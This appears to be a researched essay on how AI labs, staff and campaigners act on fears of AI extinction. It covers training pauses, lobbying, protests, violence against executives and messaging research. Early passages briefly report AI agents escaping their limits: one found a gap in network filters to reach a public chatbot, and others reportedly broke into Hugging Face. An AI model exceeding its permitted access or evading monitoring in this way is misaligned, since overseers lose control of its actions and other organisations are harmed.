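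In early August OpenAI paused some internal work on a forthcoming model, Astra, after finding it much better at hacking than earlier models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). On 18 August it paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Axios described the 18 August pause more narrowly, as a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns by trial and error.

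OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for concern: the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might have reached the critical level for hacking. A policy written beforehand therefore seems to have affected what the company did, although the attack alone might have been enough to cause a pause.

The September pause followed another escape, on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It resumed work on 1 October, after 11 days (Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*). By then it had barred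 internet access during frontier training (KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*).

OpenAI said its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. Having the assumptions written down made it obvious which one had failed. Eight days after the escape, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases, with the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power, an aspiration.

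These pauses meet one condition for showing that a belief shaped a decision, because OpenAI stopped work while its competitors could continue. But self-interest alone might have led to the same result. OpenAI's models had just broken into another company, so it had legal and commercial reasons to tighten its controls, whatever it thought about extinction.

OpenAI later cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common rules. On 1 December, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) described a plan by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to require every developer to show that its safeguards worked before passing agreed limits. They didn't say where the limits should be.

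### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had also paused model launches and would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a typical lead is three months, the delay could use up nearly half of it.

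Anthropic's decision to stop one training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a pause in AI research. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low. Anthropic did not stop the research that makes training more effective, so researchers can start the next run later with better methods.

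In the invented example, a year of preparation lowered the risk by three points, so three days would lower it by about 0.02 points. The delay's main benefit is more likely to come from what Anthropic does with the time, such as protecting the model from theft, which would make it safer even if it arrived on almost the same date.

The waiting period could matter more if Anthropic kept it up. Lifland expects a 14-day wait, applied throughout the period in which AI automates its own development, to delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Amodei wants a law to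 require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

A wait delays progress by only a few months because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is slightly worse. In his first essay on pacing, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If longer waits delayed progress in the same proportion as Gould and Bostock found for a 60-day wait, gaining one year would take a wait of nearly six months.

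One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether even the six weeks were less of a sacrifice than they looked, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim this public. Readers can't settle the question from Amodei's essay, but outside evaluators with access to Anthropic's training plans could.

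Amodei still considers stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He doesn't say what evidence would convince him.

### Whether companies exaggerate the danger

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (April 2026), Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, accuses AI companies of using the risk of extinction as a lobbying strategy. He compares them with tobacco companies, which responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead talk about future dangers, which makes present harms look smaller and lets the companies claim that only they can handle such a powerful technology. He doubts that they planned this together and thinks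 it more likely that they saw the story worked.

His best example is the open letter of March 2023 that called for a moratorium on training more powerful models. Musk signed it and launched xAI the same year. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind didn't sign it, but two months later they signed the extinction statement, which contained no call to stop.

Kayser-Bril also says that government documents from before the companies' warnings, such as American ones from 2016, never listed societal collapse among AI's risks. But a White House report on AI from October 2016 discussed the fear that superintelligent machines could drive humans extinct. It concluded that long-term concerns like this should have little effect on current policy. The companies' warnings may have made officials take the idea more seriously, but they didn't introduce it.

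Several people at leading AI companies were worried about AI before they had anything to sell. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, called AI his number one risk for the century in 2011. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, co-wrote a paper on AI accidents in 2016. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says that his former manager, Evan Hubinger, had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before language models made money. Benton had less reason to flatter Anthropic after leaving it.

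Critics are partly right that fear of AI helps companies raise money, though not in the way they usually mean. It helped Anthropic raise money from people who shared the fear. Jaan Tallinn, who has funded research on existential risk for years, led the company's first big investment round in 2021. The next year, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, whose leaders shared that concern, provided most of a $580 million round. Amazon and Google invested far more from 2023 onwards, for ordinary commercial reasons.

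By 2026 Anthropic's prospectus for public investors acknowledged existential risks, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*. This is weak evidence that the company sincerely believes in those risks, because American companies have to disclose serious risks when they sell shares and can be sued if they don't.

Lobbying records are better evidence of whether OpenAI used warnings of extinction to win favourable rules, because its lobbyists should then have raised them. In 2022 the company instead told European officials that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents *Time* published the next year. Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, but OpenAI then opposed California's SB 1047, and in March 2025 it asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. Its spending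 on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Most of this resembles the familiar industry strategy of resisting rules, which Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies have replaced.

Anthropic backed SB 53 and has paid for campaigns in favour of regulation, but in 2024 it asked California's legislators to remove most of the state's power under SB 1047 to act before a disaster. That is a strange request from a company that fears irreversible harm, but Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew enough about safety practices to write them into law.

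The evidence suggests that these companies are more likely to be acting from both sincere fear and ordinary self-interest than to have invented the danger. That isn't much of a defence, because a company that believes in the risk of extinction and lobbies against binding limits on it may be doing something worse than misleading people about a risk it made up.

### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

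On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to researchers at frontier developers. He admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved, and he thinks others are doing the same. He rejects each company's claim that it must reach recursive self-improvement before its less responsible rivals do. He also says safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the aim of making the next model easier to ship.

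Safety research has sped up AI before. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, showed how to train AI systems using human judgements of their behaviour. They were trying to make AI do what people want. The same method later turned an erratic text generator into ChatGPT.

Bengio acknowledges that people inside the companies have more information and resources than outsiders. He has an interest in whether they stay, since he wants them to join organisations like LawZero, his non-profit, which is trying to build AI that remains under human control. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero.

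The strength of his case depends on the job. Employees who work on pretraining, as Jacob Coxon did, make models more capable, so the company slows down a little when one leaves. When someone who guards the model weights leaves, the company may lose some protection without slowing down. In both cases, the effect also depends on who replaces them. Benton describes colleagues who fear that less conscientious people would take their place. This fear is most reasonable for jobs that many people could do, but any one careful person also makes the least difference in those jobs.

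Employees who stay can also act together. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Employees could make the same threat to demand a slowdown, but doing so would put their own money at risk. In 2023, many of them had a financial reason to want Altman back, because his dismissal had put in doubt a share sale from which they stood to make money.

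Leaving an AI company can be a strong signal of concern because it is expensive. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, expecting to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI eventually let him keep them. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team working on control of superintelligence, resigned that May and said safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, so OpenAI lost an experienced safety researcher to another frontier developer.

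Benton left Anthropic for METR, which evaluates AI companies from outside. He thinks the public will support limits on AI only if it can see what the companies are doing. Anthropic now lets independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Amodei wants the law to require this of every frontier developer. If that happens, access to information will be a weaker reason to stay at an AI company.

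## How campaigners choose between lobbying, mass protest and direct action

People outside the AI companies can't slow a training run by resigning, so they have to influence someone who can slow it. A campaign's theory of change is its account of how its actions should produce the result it wants. In campaigns about catastrophic AI risk, this theory depends mostly on how soon the campaigners expect the danger, whether they think technical work can remove it, and what they think makes politicians act.

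### One decision under two sets of beliefs

Suppose a campaign group has $1 million and wants a law on superintelligence. It can brief legislators, which gives a 2% chance of success each year from the start. Or it can recruit volunteers across the country, which achieves nothing for four years and then gives a 6% chance each year. These numbers are invented, but they lead to very different choices:

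| Chance of a law before superintelligence arrives | Arrival in 3 years | Arrival in 6 years | Arrival in 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief legislators | 5.9% | 11.4% | 21.5% |
| Build a mass movement | 0% | 11.6% | 39.0% |

Suppose one campaign director expects superintelligence in three years and thinks known precautions would make it reasonably safe if every company used them. She should brief legislators and ask them to make the precautions compulsory. She might also work with the companies directly, since they could adopt the precautions without waiting for a law. Another director, who expects superintelligence in 12 years and doubts that any precautions would work, should build the movement and ask for a ban.

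The example assumes that legislators will sometimes act on a good briefing alone. If they act only when voters pressure them, the top row falls to zero and the first director has no good option. Many campaigners who expect superintelligence within a few years still organise protests, probably because they think briefings without public pressure are useless.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, argues for persuading a small number of policymakers. It estimates that 100 to 1,000 of them largely determine how seriously governments take AI, and that most have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. But it counts only about 500 people in AI safety governance worldwide, and roughly 3.6 researchers for every advocate in the United States. Industry is better represented, with companies holding 84 of the 97 senior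 European Commission meetings on AI in 2023 and civil society groups 12.

The essay says 40 members of Congress have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, and that the number doubles every five and a half months. Growth from five to 40 is only three doublings in more than three years, so either the pace picked up recently or the essay overstates it. The essay counts about three members who would push for safety even to their own disadvantage. It discloses that its writer runs an organisation that does the kind of work it recommends.

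### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the developers refused. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading developer paused.

*Why They're Worried* (2023), which is based on interviews with experts who signed the open letter calling for a pause, found that many sincerely wanted one but that none had strong confidence it was realistic. They saw the letter as a way to get attention, and it did that well. In April 2023, 12 members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act replied publicly. They disagreed with some of the letter's more alarmist statements but accepted its main message, called for a world summit and promised rules for powerful general-purpose models.

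The Parliament already had such rules on its agenda because of ChatGPT, so the letter can't be the only reason it pursued them. But a written reply from the people drafting a law is better evidence of influence than most campaigns can offer.

The institute can afford to try several strategies. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave it cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million. It has since offered grants to religious groups working on AI, and its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence sought signatures from well beyond the scientists and technologists who dominated the first letter. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), it is also PauseAI's largest single funder, so some groups that look like separate parts of a movement depend on the same money.

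### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, founded in London in 2023, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. It lobbies legislators one at a time and helps members of the public write to them. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* reports that the group has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024, and that over 125 lawmakers in Britain and over 30 in Canada support its campaign.

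The British legislators who support ControlAI's campaign make up a bit under 9% of both houses of Parliament. That is impressive for a small group, though Britain still has no law on frontier AI. A legislator risks little by adding a name, and we can't tell from ControlAI's figures how many supporters would vote for a ban that put their constituents out of work.

### MIRI's turn from research to public argument

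The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent most of its first two decades on the mathematics of making advanced AI safe. In January 2024 it announced that this research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time, and that it would now prioritize policy and communication. It wanted governments to stop frontier AI development.

MIRI's decision to stop prioritizing research is one of the clearest cases of a belief changing a strategy. It had built its staff, reputation and donor base around research, and it published its reasons for the change. A group just looking for an excuse to continue would have said the research needed more time.

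*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president, Nate Soares, came out in September 2025 and became a New York Times bestseller. Three months later, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe policymakers in Washington who think the companies have AI under control, and people in the industry who say regulation will solve the problem. If that is right, many officials would only need to learn that the companies don't claim to have a solution.

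The book's best-documented policy result is Brad Sherman's bill, on which Soares advised. But an official whom MIRI convinces that anything short of a global halt ends in extinction may decide the problem is hopeless and work on something else.

### PauseAI's volunteers

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023, and it held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It now has local chapters in many countries. Holly Elmore leads a separate organisation, PauseAI US, which in April 2026 both demonstrated on Capitol Hill and met with members of Congress.

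PauseAI wants an international agreement to pause the most powerful systems until there is clear consensus that people can build and govern them safely. When the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said a pause would let other countries exploit AI to Britain's disadvantage, PauseAI's *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI* replied that no serious advocate wanted Britain to stop alone. That answers her objection, but it means protesters in London are asking their government for something only the United States and China can deliver.

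PauseAI rejects lawbreaking and vets its volunteers. Its protests have been small, and they have worked best as a supplement to lobbying. In June 2025, it protested outside Google DeepMind's London office over the company's promises on safety testing. In August, 60 British politicians signed PauseAI's letter accusing the company of breaking those promises. Google said it was keeping them.

### Stop AI's blockades and the hunger strikes

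Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter wanted PauseAI to break the law. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Kirchner and Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 and began blocking the entrances to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco.

Blockades of AI companies can delay them for an hour or so, but they are mainly meant to show that ordinary people take the danger seriously enough to go to jail, and to bring the argument before a jury. Wynd Kaufmyn, 69, joined a blockade in February 2025 in which protesters chained OpenAI's doors. In June 2026 a jury convicted her of trespassing to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse, according to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026). She was sentenced to 14 days in jail, less time already served. ynet's *"הראשונה בעולם"* (2026) reports that the jury was not convinced that fear of superintelligence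 justified breaking the law.

In September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters that lasted about a month. Two other activists fasted outside Google DeepMind in London, Michaël Trazzi for about one week and Denys Sheremet for about two. Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if the other developers did the same.

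During the hunger strike, Hassabis did not make the statement Trazzi wanted. The following January, an interviewer at Davos asked him whether he would support a pause if every company and country joined in, and he said he thought so, which is close to what Trazzi had wanted. However, Hassabis had long favoured international coordination, so he might have given the same answer without the strike.

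Direct action has since spread to people with no record in these groups. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) describes how police removed 13 students after a two-hour occupation in Washington that August. So far, no law or company policy can be traced to a blockade, an occupation or a fast. The people involved have sacrificed their health and freedom, so they clearly believe what they say, but their sincerity is little evidence of whether the tactic works.

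### Whether radicals help moderates

Supporters of disruption can say that it is meant to build support for a movement's moderates rather than win concessions directly. The radical flank effect is the effect that a movement's most radical members have on support for its moderates. Radicals might help by making moderates look reasonable, or do harm by making the whole cause look irrational.

In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, London's orbital motorway. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after that week about Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth, an older and more moderate group. They reported in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024 that support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth afterwards.

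A rise of 2.6 percentage points is small. The study also had no comparison group that missed the protests, so other news that fortnight could have affected the answers. A 2022 experiment by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg avoided that problem by randomly assigning people to read about a radical group or not. It too found that radical tactics increased support for the moderates, who seemed less extreme by comparison.

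The effect probably carries over to AI only weakly at present, because it depends on an audience that can tell the two groups apart. Most British adults had known of Friends of the Earth for decades, but few Americans could say which of PauseAI and Stop AI blocks doors, and the similar names add to the confusion. Friends of the Earth also had an established set of demands for people to move towards, whereas PauseAI and Stop AI both want development to stop and differ mainly in what they will do to achieve it.

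Support for an organisation also affects policy only indirectly. AI's low salience suggests that officials largely follow their own beliefs about it. If they do, a small gain in PauseAI's popularity would matter less than a blockade's effect on the staff of a senator who was considering a meeting.

### Threats and attacks in 2025 and 2026

Stop AI lost control of its radical wing. In November 2025 Kirchner allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. He then disappeared, and was still missing in April 2026. Callers told police that he had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices, and the company told staff to shelter in place. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025.

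On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of the attack. They say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill everyone inside, and that he was carrying the names and addresses of AI executives. Fortune (2026) reports that the authorities found a manifesto warning of humanity's extinction. Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, and his lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

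Other incidents have looser links to fear of extinction, or none. Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two people over a shot fired near Altman's home, but the motive was unclear. That same month, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers" (*Beyond Misuse*). An essay in New Humanist mentions a possible link to the "Zizians", a small group whose members face charges over several killings. Some members came from circles that worried about AI, but the victims were not involved in building it.

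The campaign groups condemned the attack on Altman at once. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) called it "utterly indefensible". PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) disclosed that the suspect had held no role in the group but had posted 34 messages on its public Discord server over two years. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and left when told it would.

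The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported that some Silicon Valley figures blamed critics of AI for inspiring the attack. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, speaking to Goldman, accepted that Elmore never advocates violence, but argued that telling anxious young people that extinction is imminent will drive a few of them to extremes. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, replied that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups that want regulation or a pause.

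If the manifesto is genuine, belief in extinction risk at least influenced the choice of target. But AI executives have warned of extinction too, and a rule against such warnings would silence anyone who believed them. It is reasonable to ask people who raise the alarm to also say plainly which actions the risk does not justify.

### Whether belief in extinction could justify violence

HSToday's *Violence Against AI Has Started, and It is Following a Familiar Pattern* says that for someone who sincerely expects a technology to wipe out humanity, "almost any act can seem justified". Critics of the movement sometimes use the same reasoning as a taunt, saying that anyone who really believed in the danger would be bombing data centres.

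A high p(doom) is not enough to justify violence, contrary to the taunt. As with the two officials who both said 10%, the choice depends on how much an action would change the risk. Killing an executive would not change it much, because the company would appoint another and its rivals would carry on, and it could easily raise the risk. *You can't trust violence*, an essay by an advocate who had phoned AI companies to warn them about Kirchner, argues that attacks would discredit the movement, give governments an excuse to suppress dissent and turn AI into a security matter. That would make public oversight harder, along with the international cooperation that every serious proposal for a halt depends on.

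The essay also cites Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's finding that about 53% of major nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. Most of those campaigns sought to remove governments or win independence, so the figures are at best a rough guide for people campaigning for regulation.

These are all arguments that violence wouldn't work, so they wouldn't persuade someone convinced that it would. Other reasons to reject violence apply even if it would work. PauseAI says everyone, including Altman, deserves to be safe. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk are also too uncertain to justify killing anyone, and the people most confident in their own estimates are the least likely to notice a mistake.

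Critics often point out that Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, but he was describing how to enforce a treaty. A state that enforces a public agreement gives warning and answers for its decision, unlike an individual who throws a petrol bomb. The proposal is still dangerous because an airstrike could start a war, but it does not endorse attacks by private individuals.

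PauseAI argues that peaceful movements make lone attacks less likely because they give frightened people something constructive to do. This claim is plausible but unproven. The suspect in the Altman case had found both groups' forums, and Kirchner had started one of the groups.

### Alliances with labour, child-safety and religious groups

The campaign against catastrophic AI risk is small and could draw on the members of larger movements. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, represents nearly 15 million workers. Churches and parents' groups also reach voters who don't read papers on AI alignment.

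Safety advocates had a bad early relationship with AI ethics researchers, who were natural allies. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) recounts that the pause letter outraged these researchers, and that one of them, Joanna Bryson, called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference". They thought safety advocates ignored the social causes of harm.

Some safety advocates are equally wary of alliances. After Transformer, a publication about AI, ran an article urging the movement to broaden, one reader objected that unemployment is a problem of governance rather than safety, and that it made no sense to centre "the most impacted" when extinction would affect everyone. Another feared that joining a list of left-wing causes would make the issue partisan, and pointed out that a purely left-wing movement won't persuade a right-wing administration. Newcomers, by contrast, complained that organisations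 made people who didn't share their expectation of doom feel crazy or unwelcome.

The worry about partisanship is well founded, since Democrats are already much more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious. But that is a reason to choose allies from both parties, and religious conservatives and parents' groups could help. Diluted aims are harder to avoid. CeSIA's head describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten organisations, most of which privately took catastrophic risk seriously. CeSIA declined to sign the text, which referred repeatedly to unacceptable risks but never named one, in case officials dismissed it.

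Alliances have nevertheless produced one of campaigners' largest policy results, the Senate's vote to keep state AI laws, which left California free to pass SB 53. Child-safety advocates and musicians did much of the campaigning, and people worried about extinction could not have won the vote alone. The allies had to agree that states should be allowed to regulate AI, but they didn't have to agree about superintelligence.

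The AI incidents of 2026 may make such agreements easier. In November the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The complaint opens with the agents that escaped from OpenAI in July, then cites incidents involving an Australian health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. A consumer lawyer can object to these incidents without having a view on p(doom), and someone who fears extinction can see them as early signs of it.

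## Whether warnings of extinction persuade and mobilise people

Campaigners who want parents and consumer groups as allies have to decide how much to say about extinction. A warning may change what people believe, how worried they are, which policies they support and what they do. Evidence that it changes one of these doesn't show that it changes the others. Someone can think extinction is likely without worrying much about it, or support a pause in AI development for years without ever writing to a legislator.

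People can believe that AI will probably cause human extinction and still not treat it as a political priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in late May and early June 2026, 27% said AI would probably drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues, according to Jain, in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but ranked other issues higher, which leaves about 2% who expected extinction and prioritised AI. That is roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else. Rounding makes both ratios rough, but voters who expected extinction were evidently not much more likely than others to prioritise AI.

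### A test of 18 messages

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested which warnings about AI would make 1,063 Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 short messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages.

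This method is called maximum difference scaling. In its simplest form, a message's score is the share of times people chose it as best minus the share of times they chose it as worst. Together, the people in the sample saw each message about 3,500 times. If they picked one as best 1,050 times (30%) and as worst 700 times (20%), it would score 10%.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, which did well however the researchers worded them. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

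Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular sentence could pull down its average. Without a very unpopular line about a chatbot therapist, for example, the mental health theme would have scored about zero. Better wording might also have improved the existential risk theme's score, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than style.

The scores are also relative, so the test doesn't show that extinction warnings put people off. If respondents had found all 18 messages persuasive but slightly preferred the ones about jobs, extinction could still have come last. Average scores also don't show whether a message strongly motivates a small number of people. A campaign might reasonably prefer a message about extinction that got 1% of people to sign a petition and one in 1,000 to volunteer every week over a message about jobs that got 2% to sign but no volunteers.

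All four researchers work for organisations with an interest in the answer: the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. But the researchers also say early warnings of mortal danger moved them, so they had some reason to hope such warnings would work on others.

People are poor judges of what would make them act. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes an experiment with more than 350,000 Facebook users, run with the protest group Extinction Rebellion. The researchers advertised local climate events with either an urgent instruction or a polite invitation. The urgent version did better, contrary to what earlier focus groups had suggested.

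To get closer to real behaviour, the British research group Social Change Lab planned experiments with about 1,600 people in its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. In the larger trial it published in March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that total doesn't show which harm persuaded them. Two tests with different designs suggest that extinction is a weak opening message for the average person, though both took place before September 2026.

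### Three psychological explanations

Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why extinction warnings fail. The first is that people avoid thinking about death. They draw on terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of death become anxious, defend their existing worldview and reject the message. By this account, people notice a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and then dismiss it.

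This is the least convincing of the three. In a replication published in 2022, more than a dozen laboratories failed to reproduce one of the theory's classic findings, that thinking about death makes Americans more hostile to criticism of their country. The message test also fits the theory badly, because weapons of mass destruction did better than existential risk even though they also remind people of mass death. Teenagers' suicides, another reminder of death, finally got the public searching for "AI regulation".

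The second reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. If AI can complete a one-hour task today and the length of task it can complete doubles every five months, it will be able to complete tasks of about 28 hours in two years' time. Someone who expects an extra hour every five months would predict just under six hours. Even highly educated people make this mistake, including those who know about it.

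Poor intuition about growth may well explain why many people think the danger is distant. It is a weaker explanation for the low score for existential risk, because someone can understand the claim that AI could end humanity without projecting a trend. Forecasters and AI specialists have also underestimated AI's progress, yet many of the specialists are worried.

The third reason, a lack of personal reference, fits the results best. Most people know what it is like to fear for a job or a child, but nobody has experienced a takeover by AI. However, the research behind this explanation mainly found that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves, not that they are more likely to act on it. Respondents over 65, most of them probably retired, were among the keenest on messages about jobs, and people without children ranked the messages about children second. Familiarity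 and concern for others may therefore matter as much as self-interest.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of the three mechanisms affects how people respond to AI. Another possibility is that people feel powerless. A parent can imagine a petition leading to an age limit on chatbots but may doubt that one could stop superintelligence. If so, campaigners could keep the warning and pair it with an achievable demand.

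The paper instead recommends campaigning first on harms people already care about, in the hope of winning safety tests, audits and liability rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. It concedes that such a campaign could win nothing beyond parental controls, which would do nothing to prevent loss of control over AI.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics who put present harms first complain that warnings of extinction attract too much attention. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in 2024 that focusing on existential threats "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, called the warnings a diversion by people who were also investing heavily in AI companies. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects these and similar statements,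 including a *Nature* editorial which argued that the warnings feed an international race and let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. Others read about harms it already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about its benefits.

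Headlines about AI catastrophe made study participants more afraid of catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Participants remained much more worried about biased decisions and job losses than about extinction.

A few headlines made participants more worried, which also counts against the idea that most people simply dismiss warnings of extinction. But extinction messages do badly when people choose what would make them act, so a warning can worry people without mobilising them.

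The experiments can't settle the whole dispute, because a survey participant can worry about several things at once. A newspaper has only one front page, and a legislature has a limited number of days. Swoboda and colleagues therefore examine the claim in a broader form. As they reconstruct it, talk of existential risk has four effects that together lead to the neglect of present harms:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
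- It helps executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation.
- It lets companies steer public discussion towards future dangers.
- It leads politicians to legislate about future systems.

Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that warnings of extinction attract investment in AI, give executives more influence over policy or distract lawmakers from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation. Tobacco and energy executives have long influenced policy too, usually while playing down the dangers. And California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes the same year he vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, though they accept that there may be some trade-offs.

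One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. The weakness in their argument is that present harms could still be getting attention, but less than they would have got without the debate about superintelligence. Suppose a parliamentary committee used to spend four days a year on biased algorithms, and now spends six on them and ten on superintelligence. The time spent on bias has risen, but without the debate about superintelligence it might have risen to 12 days.

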